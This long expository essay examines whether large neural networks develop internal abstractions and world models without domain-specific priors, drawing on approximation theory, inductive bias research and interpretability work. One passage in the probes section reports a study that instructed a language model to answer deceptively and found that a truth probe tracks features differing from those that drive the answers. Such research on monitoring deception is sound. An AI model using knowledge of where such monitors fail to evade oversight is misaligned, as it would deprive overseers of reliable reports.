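# Do large neural networks develop internal abstractions and submodels without strong built-in priors?

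## The claim, and what would count as an internal model

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes until the function fits a set of examples. Such networks now recognise images, write text and software, and control robots. Their designers decide how a network learns but do not specify what it learns, and the trained network is hard to interpret because it consists of millions or billions of unlabelled numbers.

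A neural network trained only to fit examples might learn concepts and working models of whatever produced the examples, or it might learn only surface regularities that happen to give the right answers. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace attempts to answer this question back to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks could learn units that represented interpretable features. Around 2015, researchers who examined individual units in networks trained on text found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length, although nobody had labelled these features for the network.

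One influential view holds that a general-purpose network, given enough varied data, will form its own abstractions and submodels of nearly any domain, with little or no help from people who know the domain. An abstraction here is an internal variable that the network uses and that stays the same across inputs that share a property but differ on the surface. For example, a variable might be active for any plural subject, whether "keys" or "senators", and determine the form of the verb. A submodel is a set of linked internal variables that mirrors the states and transitions of one part of the process behind the data. For example, a group of variables might record where each piece stands in a chess game and change correctly with every move.

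### Networks, layers and training

A network passes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or a code for each word in a sentence, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds them up in many different combinations, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, such as replacing negative results with zero. In symbols, a layer turns a list x into a list h = σ(Wx + b), where the table W holds the weights, b holds offsets added to the sums, and σ is the nonlinear function. Without σ, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums. Each entry of h belongs to one unit, or neuron, and h becomes the input of the next layer.

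The architecture is the fixed structure that designers choose before training. In a plain network (a multilayer perceptron), every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position of an image. A transformer, the basis of today's language models, has attention layers that let each position in a sequence use information from other positions.

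Training usually starts from random weights. The network makes a prediction, a formula called the loss scores how wrong it was, and gradient descent adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For example, suppose a network has a single weight w and predicts wx, and the right answer for x = 2 is 6. If w starts at 1, the prediction is 2 and the loss, here the squared error, is 16. The slope of the loss with respect to w is 2(wx − 6)x = −16, so a step of one tenth of the slope moves w up to 2.6. The prediction becomes 5.2 and the loss falls to 0.64. Training a large network repeats this process for billions of weights over enormous numbers of examples. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, and the loss is higher the less probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next.

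After training, a network's weights are fixed, but its internal activity, the list h at each layer, changes with the input. Claiming that a network has an internal model of something mostly means claiming that some part of this activity varies with the state of that thing. The loss depends only on outputs, so training doesn't directly reward such a correspondence. If one appears, it does so either because it helps prediction or as a by-product.

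### The argument in premises

The case for self-made abstractions runs as follows.

1. Large networks can represent almost any function.
2. Training on large, varied data selects a function that predicts well on new cases.
3. The cheapest way to predict well is to represent the structure behind the data.
4. So abstractions and submodels form without anyone building in knowledge of the domain.

Premise 1 rests on universal approximation theorems and is weaker than it sounds. *Deep learning as program synthesis* points out that the constructions in the proofs amount to a continuous version of a lookup table. A network that can represent anything can represent a memorised list just as well as a theory. In Premise 2, "new cases" could mean fresh examples from the same source as the training data, or out-of-distribution examples, which differ systematically from the training data. A network can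 do very well on one kind and badly on the other.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave its best-known formulation in March 2023, when he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality". The writer Gwern had set out the reasoning at length in 2020, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, after the release of the language model GPT-3. Gwern describes training as a series of ever smaller reductions in the number of bits needed to predict each character of text. A predictor that guesses at random needs 8 bits. Matching the frequencies of letters and spaces reduces that to about 5 bits, learning real words and punctuation to 3 or 4, and learning associations between words to a little under 3. The errors that remain are rare and depend on meaning. A model that always picks the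 right pronoun for a named person beats one that chooses randomly between "he" and "she" by less than 0.02 bits per character, and remembering which characters in a story are dead helps far less. People predict text at around 0.7 bits per character. Gwern argues that a network can eliminate the last few tenths of a bit separating it from people only by representing what the text is about.

Gwern argues that a network with enough data will learn a general procedure for addition instead of memorising sums, because the procedure eventually takes less space. Tens of thousands of memorised sums may fit into the space the procedure needs. But there are a million pairs of numbers below 1,000, and the internet contains arithmetic of every kind, so a table of memorised sums keeps growing while the procedure stays the same size.

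The argument is ambiguous because "cheapest" can mean the fewest weights, the shortest description, or the solution that gradient descent reaches soonest, and these may be different solutions. Gwern concedes that networks learn memorised fragments and superficial features first, so the argument depends on data varied enough, and training long enough, for general solutions to replace these shortcuts. With less varied data, the "cheapest" solution may well be a bag of heuristics, which is a set of many narrow rules that together give right answers on familiar inputs without one general method.

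A different objection applies even to an ideal learner. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025), a blog essay, argues that a text is consistent with a very large number of hypotheses about its causes. A perfect reasoner would weigh them correctly but might still be undecided, because a system that only reads cannot run the experiment that would tell them apart. The essay adds that training on text rewards predicting whatever is likely to come next, whether or not it is true. On this view, good prediction pushes a network towards a structure that could have produced the data, but not necessarily the one that did. Gwern also raised doubts, including that methods that are universal in theory are easy to invent and usually need impossible resources, but took GPT-3's performance as the answer to them. That answer supports premise 2 much better than premise 3, because loss measures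 only the network's outputs.

Different kinds of evidence therefore bear on different parts of the argument. Approximation theorems concern only premise 1. Scores on unseen cases test premise 2, but they test premise 3 only indirectly, because a right answer does not show how the network produced it and a wrong answer may come from a sound internal model used badly. Support for premise 3 requires either a theorem that good prediction requires a network to represent the hidden state (the true situation behind the data, which the network never sees directly) or an inspection of networks trained on worlds that researchers know completely, such as the board game Othello. The conclusion, statement 4, needs experiments that change one source of structure at a time. Li and Webb (2026) tested this conclusion in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* by training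 transformers and plain networks on the same abstract sequences while varying the diversity of the data. Inspections of large language models show whether internal structure exists at scale, and comparisons between independently trained networks show whether it recurs. But any one language model combines an architecture, a training recipe and a body of data, so finding an abstraction inside it does not show which of the three produced it.

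### Where a bias can sit, and how strong it is

Suppose a learner sees that 1 gives 2, 2 gives 4, and 3 gives 6. Doubling fits these examples, but so does 2x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) for any c, because the added term is zero at all three points. At x = 4 the formula gives 8 + 6c, which can be any number. Something other than the examples must therefore determine which function the learner chooses.

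A learner's inductive bias, or prior, is whatever makes it prefer some functions over others that fit the training data equally well. Tom Mitchell gave "bias" this sense in 1980. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) recounts his proof that a learner without any bias can do no better than memorise. A system that works on new cases therefore cannot literally have "no prior".

A bias can enter through the architecture, the training procedure or the data. The architecture makes some functions easy to express and others awkward or impossible. The training procedure includes the random starting weights, the objective, the rule for updating weights, any penalty on large weights, and the decision about when to stop. The data favour regularities that appear often and in many forms. *The FIL Hypothesis* (2026) repeats a similar scheme from the literature on "informed machine learning", which adds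 the final choice among candidate solutions as a separate point of entry. When engineers train several networks and keep the best, that choice is in effect one more step of the training procedure.

It is often hard to tell where a network's prior comes from. Networks tend to favour simple functions, and many researchers credited this to gradient descent. According to *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), work on untrained networks has since shown that the architecture alone can account for this preference.

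The strength of a bias is a separate matter from its location. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes a learner that fits polynomials of very high order but pays a penalty on each coefficient, with a steeper penalty for higher powers of x. The learner can use any of these powers, but it uses high ones only when lower powers fit the data poorly. Given the three examples above and a steep enough penalty, it would learn a function very close to doubling. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias and contrasts it with a restriction, such as allowing only straight lines. The penalty contains no information about what x and y are, so the bias is generic rather than specific to a domain.

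A strong built-in prior is a hand-designed inductive bias that encodes facts about a particular domain, such as the laws of motion or the rules of grammar. Convolution falls somewhere between a strong prior and none. Wilson describes constructing it from a plain network by deleting the connections between distant pixels and forcing the remaining filters to share weights across the image. This hard constraint reflects the facts that nearby pixels in photographs belong together and that moving a cat within the image doesn't change what it is, but it encodes nothing about cats, edges or light.

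Much of the dispute comes from switching between these senses. If a transformer learns grammar from text, that shows that the strong prior, a built-in grammar, was unnecessary, but not that learning needs no bias. Transformers do have biases, but this doesn't bear on statement 4 unless those biases encode grammar. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics, the linguists Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald argue that the success of language models is compatible with innate biases but counts against the idea that those biases must be narrowly linguistic and absolute. Two of their critics, Rawski and Heinz, question whether general biases can be meaningfully distinguished from domain-specific ones, since every learner has a fixed set of hypotheses it can entertain and every bias belongs to a particular architecture. Futrell and Mahowald answer that this usage makes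 every learner trivially domain-specific. The usual test in cognitive science is whether the biases confine the learner to one domain, and a transformer's biases do not. Their reply is persuasive on this point, but convolution still falls between general and domain-specific, as does anything else that helps most with one kind of data without being confined to it.

Training data should be treated as a separate source of a network's concepts. Text written by people is already organized around human concepts. If a network trained on it ends up with those concepts, it did so without an engineer building them in, but also without discovering them in raw experience.

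### What counts as an internal model

An internal model of the process behind the data is usually called a "world model", but researchers use the term for quite different things. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) observes that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how its generated frames look, while a specialist in reinforcement learning (training by reward) asks whether it improves performance, so their reports of progress cannot be compared. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) instead proposes defining a world model as a mechanism that compresses the joint pattern of an agent's observations and actions as far as possible.

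For the question of what forms inside an ordinary network, the most usable definition comes from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*. Their illustration is a robot vacuum cleaner. There is a world W, the living room. A camera turns the state of the room into input data X; call this observation function α. The network computes a function f from X to Y, the commands for the motors. Now cut the network at some layer. Its first part, f₁, turns the image into internal activity Z, and its second part, f₂, turns that activity into commands. The activity contains a world model M, here a floor plan with the robot's position marked on it, if two routes from the room to the floor plan agree. One route runs through the network: look at the room, compute the activity, then apply a map g that reads the floor plan off the activity. The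 other skips the network and simplifies the room directly, by a modelling function φ₁. The condition is

φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α,

where the small circle means "applied after".

As it stands, the condition is empty, because one could pick any g and call the result the model. Li and colleagues therefore require both g and φ₁ to come from classes of simple functions that the researcher fixes in advance. Typically g is a linear map, a weighted sum of unit activities. Nobody can write down the living room mathematically, so for φ₁ they accept functions that a person can understand and apply, such as a human labeller's judgement. Since hardly any network computes its task perfectly, they take the equation to hold to a good approximation.

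The definition concerns the inside of a network and disregards its score. A lookup table illustrates why. A program that stored every possible sequence of moves in tic-tac-toe with the resulting board would predict the board perfectly, but Li and colleagues see no use in saying that it has a model of the game. The program would work the same way if the stored boards were arbitrary.

The table is also a hard case for the definition. If each row is a unit that turns on when its sequence of moves occurs, a linear map can assign any board to any row. It then recovers the board without error, but only because the map itself stores the board for each row. Requiring the map to be linear is a strong restriction only when there are few units. Li and colleagues offer a check that would catch this problem, which is to replace f₁ with a random function and see whether the same kind of map still recovers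 the model. If it does, the recovery is due to the map rather than to f₁.

### The conditions at work: a sentiment neuron

Three further conditions rule out models that are trivial or unused, and a single unit in an early language model shows how they apply. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network of 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then used its internal activity to classify reviews as positive or negative, and noticed that one unit was almost as accurate as all of them together. On IMDB film reviews, a simple threshold on that unit was right 92.30% of the time, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units.

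In Li and colleagues' terms, W is the world of reviewers and their feelings, α is the writing and collecting of reviews, and M is the writer's sentiment. The modelling function φ₁ is a human label, and g is very simple because it reads only one unit.

A world model is *learned* if no comparably simple function recovers it from the raw input. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map of many social and geographical facts, so a network fed such counts has not learned that map by this definition. In a more extreme case, Floris Takens proved that, under mild conditions, a window of 2n + 1 successive readings of a single number from an n-dimensional system contains a faithful, if distorted, copy of the whole system's dynamics.

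The sentiment unit passes on the strict reading, because no single character of a review reveals its tone. It passes only narrowly on a looser reading, because sentiment can be recovered fairly directly from the text. Radford and colleagues list an older method, a linear classifier working on short runs of words, that reached 91.87% accuracy on the same reviews. That classifier needed labelled examples to find its many weights, whereas the network learned to represent sentiment as one number without any labels, which is the more impressive part of the result.

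A world model is *emergent* if no simple function recovers it from the network's output. The sentiment unit that Radford and colleagues found is emergent in this sense because they trained their network to predict characters, and a prediction of the next character does not contain the reviewer's sentiment in any simple form. A sentiment unit would be unsurprising in a network trained to label sentiment. "Emergent" also commonly describes abilities that appear suddenly during training, but that is not the meaning here.

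A world model is *causal* if the output depends on it. In the strong version, which Li and colleagues call causally complete, the state of M determines the entire output. They think this is achievable for small synthetic tasks but will probably never hold for a system such as ChatGPT. The weaker version requires only that M determine some aspect of the output, here the tone of the text. Radford and colleagues tested this by holding the unit at 1 or at −1 while the network wrote reviews. The network wrote praise ("Best hammock ever!") when the unit was held at 1 and complaints when it was held at −1, although some of the complaints also contained approving sentences. A later paper questioned how much the unit contributes to prediction, but Li and colleagues consider that paper's results unclear.

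Models may also be *local*, valid for only some states of the world, and Li and colleagues suspect that general-purpose systems will have local models at best. The sentiment network is an example. Its accuracy on reviews of restaurants and other businesses levelled off at about 95%, slightly below that of a linear classifier working on word sequences. Radford and colleagues suggest that it had learned little about hospitality or atmosphere from product reviews. A model may also be partial because the network combines it with unrelated heuristics.

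A network can meet every condition in the definition above by representing states, even if nothing in it computes how one state leads to the next. Li and colleagues leave that computation to future work. A sentiment unit is therefore good evidence for an abstraction, but a submodel also requires evidence about transitions between states.

### Probes, interventions and superposition

In experiments, the counterpart of the map g is a probe, a simple function, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some property from a network's internal activity. They run the network on many inputs for which they know the property, record the activity at one layer, fit the probe on part of the recordings and test it on the rest.

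High accuracy may reflect the probe's own learning more than the network's, because a sufficiently powerful probe can recover anything computable from the input. John Hewitt and Percy Liang devised a control for this, summarised in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026). They gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label and trained the probe on those labels too. They judge the probe by its selectivity, which is its accuracy on the real property minus its accuracy on the random labels. A probe that does equally well on both has memorised the vocabulary. A probe's failure is also inconclusive. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that it shows only that the property is not linearly readable at that point in the network.

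Even a selective probe shows only that information is present. Li and colleagues describe a hypothetical network whose activity has two parts, one containing a perfect world model and the other containing everything the later layers read. A probe would find the world model even though it had no effect on the output. To show that a network uses the information, researchers need an intervention, which means deliberately changing internal activity to see whether the output changes as predicted. Holding the sentiment unit at −1 was one such intervention. Another is to erase whatever the probe reads and see whether performance suffers. Yanai Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021 and found that how well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered to the task. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) accordingly recommends using probes only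 to generate hypotheses for interventions to confirm.

A concept usually corresponds to a direction in the space of activity, a particular blend of many units, rather than to a single unit as sentiment seemed to. There may be more concepts than dimensions, in which case the network stores them as overlapping directions that can interfere with each other. This is called superposition. For example, two units can hold three features if their directions point 120 degrees apart. Suppose we read each feature by measuring how far the activity extends along its direction, and count negative readings as zero. If only the first feature is on, at strength 1, it reads 1 and the other two read −½, which counts as zero, so all three readings are correct. If the first and second are both on at strength 1, each reads ½ instead of 1. The scheme works well as long as features rarely occur together, and a space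 of thousands of dimensions has room for a great many directions that barely overlap. But superposition makes interventions harder, because a single unit may respond to several unrelated things and pushing activity along one direction disturbs others.

A common remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used one to compare what a probe reads with what a model uses. They told Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual true-or-false questions deceptively, and examined an established probe for truth. They ranked the dictionary's features twice, by alignment with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 2 features were in the top 16 on both lists. Removing features that ranked high on both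 lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The model still gave valid answers throughout, so the flips did not come from general damage. The flips did not restore honesty either, since in a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "true" to "false" and only 4 changed the other way.

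## What approximation theorems, no-free-lunch theorems and simplicity bias establish

The argument's first premise, that large networks can represent almost any function, has been proved in several versions. The second, that training selects a function that predicts well on new cases, has no comparable proof. A simple counting argument shows that it cannot hold for every possible source of data. Where it does hold, the network must have been biased toward some functions before training. Researchers have measured this bias directly in small networks.

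### Universal approximation

In 1989 George Cybenko proved a universal approximation theorem for networks with one hidden layer, that is, one layer of units between input and output. Take any continuous function f on a bounded region, such as all points whose coordinates lie between 0 and 1, and any error ε greater than zero. Then some finite sum

F(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N)

differs from f by less than ε everywhere in the region. Each term is one unit, and σ is an S-shaped function. Kurt Hornik showed in 1991 that the S shape is unnecessary, since any continuous, bounded function other than a constant will do. Moshe Leshno and colleagues extended the result in 1993 to unbounded functions such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. In 2020 Chulhee Yun and colleagues proved a version for transformers. Given information about the position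 of each item, a transformer can approximate any continuous function from sequences of a fixed length to sequences of the same length, again on a bounded region.

A small case can be worked out by hand. The sum

0.1·ReLU(x) + 0.2·ReLU(x − 0.1) + 0.2·ReLU(x − 0.2) + … + 0.2·ReLU(x − 0.9)

has ten units. Between 0 and 1 it traces ten straight segments that meet the curve x² at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and it is never off by more than 0.0025. Twenty units would cut the largest error to a quarter of that.

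The theorem guarantees nothing outside the region. At x = 10 this network outputs 18.1, but x² is 100. The theorem also gives no useful limit on the number of units. The recipe above divides the range of one input into ten intervals, and with ten inputs it needs a grid of ten billion cells.

The theorem does not imply that gradient descent will find suitable weights. Writing down the sum above requires knowing the target function, but a training procedure has only examples of it. The theorem also does not constrain the network's output between those examples. Suppose the training data are the squares of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. A continuous function can pass through all eleven points and still rise to 50 between two of them, and by the same theorem a network can approximate that function to any desired accuracy.

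Much older and simpler methods are universal too. Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a bounded interval. Nearest-neighbour lookup stores examples and answers each new input with the output of the closest stored one. If it stores the square of every thousandth between 0 and 1, its answers for the squares of other numbers in that range are off by at most about 0.001, and storing more closely spaced examples makes the error as small as desired. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, note that even histograms, which store one average for each interval, have an equivalent guarantee, and they consider it misleading to cite universality as the reason networks work well. A nearest-neighbour table contains no variable for anything its examples have in common, so universality alone cannot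 produce abstraction.

### Depth and functions built from simpler parts

Practical networks have many layers, which the theorems for a single hidden layer do not explain. One reason is that deep networks can represent some functions with far fewer units. For example, a "tent" function T rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x goes to 1. Two ReLU units compute it, since T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) on this interval. Feeding the output into a second copy gives two peaks, and adding a third copy gives four. Ten copies in a row use 20 units and produce 512 peaks, or 1,024 straight segments. A single hidden layer of N ReLU units can produce at most N + 1 segments from one input, so it would need at least 1,023 units. Matus Telgarsky used this construction in 2015 to prove that some functions need exponentially more units in a shallow network than in a deep one.

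Tomaso Poggio and colleagues (2017) studied a case closer to the idea of a submodel. Suppose a quantity depends on eight inputs only through a tree of functions. Four functions each combine a pair of inputs, two more combine those results in pairs, and a last one combines the remaining two values. With ten intervals per input, a single table over all eight inputs has 100 million cells, while seven two-input tables, one for each function, have 700 cells in total. A deep network can follow the tree and compute each intermediate value once. These intermediate values are the kind of internal variable that the argument for self-made abstractions requires.

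Depth offers this advantage only if the process behind the data decomposes in this way and the network's layers line up with the parts. Even then, a deep network that could represent the tree compactly can also store a table. Depth therefore supports premise 3 only if something in training favours the more compact solution.

### How many functions fit the data

Ebtekar and colleagues use a small example to show how little the data determine. A function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range. A learner sees that 4 maps to 4, 8 to 8, and 11 to 11. Each of the other 16 inputs could have any of 19 outputs, so 19¹⁶ functions, about 288 quintillion, are consistent with the observations. For each of the 19 possible outputs, exactly 19¹⁵ of these functions map 0 to that output.

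In general, with n inputs, k outputs and m observations, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the observations, and they divide evenly among the k possible answers at every unobserved input. A learner that weights them all equally therefore has one chance in k of being right on a new input. More data do not improve these odds, because even after 18 of the 19 inputs have been observed, 19 functions remain, one for each possible answer to the last. This is a no-free-lunch theorem. Averaged over all possible target functions, no learner beats chance on inputs it has not seen.

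The construction that gave rivals to doubling also gives a rival to the rule most people would guess here, that every number gives itself. The function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), reduced to its remainder after division by 19, also fits the observations but gives 9 for the input 0. One traditional answer is to consider only a small class of functions, such as straight lines. With remainders taken in the same way, there are 361 functions of the form a₁x + a₀, but there are also 361 of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, which include the rival. A small class reduces the risk of fitting the observations by accident, but counting the functions gives no reason to prefer one of these classes over the other. Preferring low powers of x doesn't solve the problem in general either, because low-degree polynomials fit some easily described rules very badly, such as rounding every number down to a multiple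 of ten.

Large networks do not generalize by being restricted to a small class of functions. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that classical learning theory guarantees similar error rates on training examples and on fresh examples from the same source, provided the class has limited capacity to fit arbitrary labels. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues tested this condition in 2017 by replacing the labels in a standard set of images with random ones, which their networks learned almost perfectly. When trained on the true labels, the same networks also classified new images well, even without the usual techniques for discouraging complicated solutions. The networks could have fitted the true labels with a function that failed on every new image, so their success must depend on which of the fitting functions they learn.

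Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a learner can't infer the right preference from earlier problems without a further assumption. They treat a list of problems as one large function that maps each problem's number to that problem's complete table of answers. In the example with 19 inputs, there are 19¹⁹ possible tables. However many complete tables a learner has seen, each of the 19¹⁹ tables comes next in equally many continuations of the list. Even if every past problem was a straight line, it wouldn't follow without a further assumption that the next one will be.

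The same limit applies to evolution. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with an infinite population of creatures, each of which computes one fixed function. Each day the creatures receive one input, and only those that give the right output survive. After three days, every survivor gives the right outputs for the three inputs seen so far. But if there are 19 possible outputs and the original population contained all functions in equal shares, only one survivor in 19 will live through a fourth day with a new input, the same proportion as on the first day. Selection produces better than random survival on new inputs only if some functions were more common than others at the start.

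A learner with no prior is therefore impossible, as Tom Mitchell had argued earlier. The theorem does not show that learning fails in practice, because we have no reason to think that all possible functions are equally likely in the real world. But it does mean that anyone who argues that networks develop their own abstractions has to name a bias and explain why it suits the world. The remaining question is whether a generic bias is enough.

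### Solomonoff induction as an ideal

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed the most general answer to this question, a method now called Solomonoff induction. It runs every possible computer program as a predictor and takes a weighted average of their predictions. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of about 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. Programs then gain or lose weight according to how well they predict.

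Suppose a 1,000-bit program predicts some data well. The method's average assigns those data at least 2^(−1000) times the probability that the program assigns them, so its total loss exceeds the program's by at most 1,000 bits, however long the data run. Over a million predictions, that is at most a thousandth of a bit per prediction. A similar bound, set by the program's length, holds for every program, so the method learns any pattern that a computer could generate, without knowledge of any domain.

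No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, because no general procedure can determine which programs will eventually produce an output. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes a broader obstacle, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam identified in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, a second program can run that predictor and always output the bit to which the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. The predictor then incurs a log loss of at least one bit at every step, on a sequence that a program of modest size generates. So no practical method can learn every computable pattern, and every practical method has a restrictive bias.

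The ideal also depends on the programming language, because a program that is short in one may be long in another. The difference between any two general-purpose languages has a fixed limit, but for a particular sequence, the choice of languages can make the difference arbitrarily large. Ebtekar and colleagues respond by measuring program length relative to everything the learner can already access, such as installed software or the web. They prove that another predictor can do substantially better than this version only if that predictor's code contains extra information about the data. They also think modern AI systems may roughly approximate this version, though they describe the evidence as preliminary.

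Sterkenburg objects that the comparison has little content, because any prediction method that a computer can run counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's under some choice of language and cut-offs. The objection is right to the extent that the resemblance alone cannot explain why networks succeed. An explanation has to identify which functions networks favour, and this requires experiments.

### Why random weights favour simple functions

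Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, study the parameter-function map, which takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes. Many settings may give the same function, so choosing weights at random is not the same as choosing functions at random.

A single unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, shows the effect. It outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than zero and 0 otherwise. If w₁, w₂ and b can each be −1, 0 or 1, the unit has 27 possible settings, while there are 16 possible functions from two binary inputs to one binary output. Twelve settings make the output always 0, and four make it always 1. The other 11 settings each produce a different non-constant function. No setting produces any of the remaining three functions, which include the one that outputs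 1 when exactly one input is 1. Settings chosen uniformly at random therefore produce a constant function with probability 16/27, compared with 2/16 if the function itself were chosen uniformly at random.

Valle Pérez and colleagues did the same with a plain network that had seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each, and one output. Seven inputs that are each 0 or 1 have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network can express almost all of them. The researchers drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. The frequencies followed Zipf's law, under which the second most common item is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. By this law, the most common function has a probability of about 1%. If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability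 of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. The estimated probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but most of that range is extrapolated, because ten billion samples are too few to measure probabilities far below one in ten billion.

The common functions were also simple. Ideally one would measure a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it, its Kolmogorov complexity, but no general procedure can calculate that length. Valle Pérez and colleagues instead wrote out each function as a string of 128 outputs and measured how far the string compresses under a Lempel–Ziv scheme, a relative of the method behind zip files. Every function with a high probability had a low complexity. Other measures, such as the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, gave similar results. The pattern agrees with a bound from algorithmic information theory,

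P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where P(f) is the probability of the function f under random weights, K(f) approximates its complexity, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. The bound does not prove that a network has such a bias. It describes the form the bias takes if there is one.

The bias arises partly because a simple function leaves many weights free. If a function needs only a few units, the other units' weights can take many different values without changing the output. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Gon Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) that functions a much narrower network could compute occupy disproportionately large regions of a wide network's weight space.

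### Weakening the bias to see whether it matters

These experiments did not show whether the preference for simple functions causes networks to predict well on new inputs. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this by varying the strength of that preference. They used a plain network with ten layers of 40 units and the S-shaped function tanh in place of ReLU. With tanh, a wider spread of random starting weights pushes the network into a "chaotic" regime and weakens its preference for simple functions. They varied the spread from 1 to 8, trained networks to zero error on 64 of the 128 input combinations, and tested them on the other 64.

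Both groups of networks fitted the training examples perfectly, but on simple targets those with a spread of 8 made many more errors on unseen inputs than those with a spread of 1. The strongly biased networks usually found functions simpler than the target, and the weakly biased ones usually found functions more complex than the target. Both did badly on very complex targets. Mingard and colleagues also included a learner that chose evenly among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data, and it did no better than chance, as the counting argument implies.

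Even the weakly biased networks were far from neutral. Under random weights with a spread of 8, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function. But this bias was too weak to offset the number of complex functions, which grows exponentially with complexity. There are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K, so for every function of complexity 20 there are about a million of complexity 40. If the probability of each function falls in proportion to 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any complexity. Mingard and colleagues found nearly this balance at a spread of 1. If the probability falls more slowly, a random network is more likely to compute a complex function because there are so many more of them, and gradient descent did not correct for this in the weakly biased networks.

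This is the clearest evidence that a generic bias can provide what premise 2 requires. The networks were plain, with nothing in them specific to the functions they learned. But the problems were tiny, and the complexity measure applies only to a function's outputs, so the result doesn't settle premise 3.

### How much gradient descent adds

Random weights and trained weights could favour different functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that gradient descent finds each solution without training error with a probability roughly proportional to the volume of weight space it occupies. Under the related volume hypothesis, solutions that work on new cases take up more of that space than solutions that don't, so almost any search would find them. If so, success on new cases is due mostly to the architecture and little to the training procedure.

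Earlier tests disagreed. Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein (2024) drew weights at random until a network made no training errors, and found that these networks did worse on new cases than networks trained by gradient descent. Another group found in 2026 that typical solutions were about as good as trained ones, or better. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) noticed that the first study used at most 32 training examples and the second used many more, and they examined the range between them.

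Drawing random weights until a network fits hundreds of images would take far too long. Pakman and colleagues instead used a method from physics, in which a computer changes a few weights at a time and steers away from combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. The record of visits can be used to estimate how many weight settings produce each combination, including very rare ones. They applied the method to small image classifiers whose weights could only be −1 or 1. The results for their smallest network, with 75,958 weights, appear below. Each accuracy is the percentage of new images classified correctly, and random guessing would score 10%.

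| Images | Training examples | Typical random solution | Gradient descent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 30.2 |
| | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 16.6 |
| | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 13.5 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 27.1 |
| | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 14.4 |
| | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 9.1 |

A network that fits 600 digits by luck alone would thus usually classify three quarters of new digits correctly. The architecture and the data therefore contribute substantially, although the architecture included a convolutional layer, which builds in some assumptions about images. Gradient descent still did better in every case. The gap usually shrank with more data, but in a deeper network trained on digits it grew from 8.3 points at 300 examples to 12.6 at 600. The training procedure therefore matters most when data are scarce. The results do not settle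 how much it matters for modern networks, which have continuous weights and far larger training sets.

### Small weights and short programs

The training procedure can also favour simple functions explicitly. Engineers commonly shrink every weight slightly at each step of training, a technique known as weight decay. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that, for one kind of network, small weights correspond to short programs. The network is a looped transformer, which applies the same block of layers again and again, and its weights are multiples of a fixed step δ. Let ‖θ‖ₚᵖ be the sum of the absolute values of the weights, each raised to the power p. Among all such networks that compute a function f, the smallest possible value satisfies

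‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

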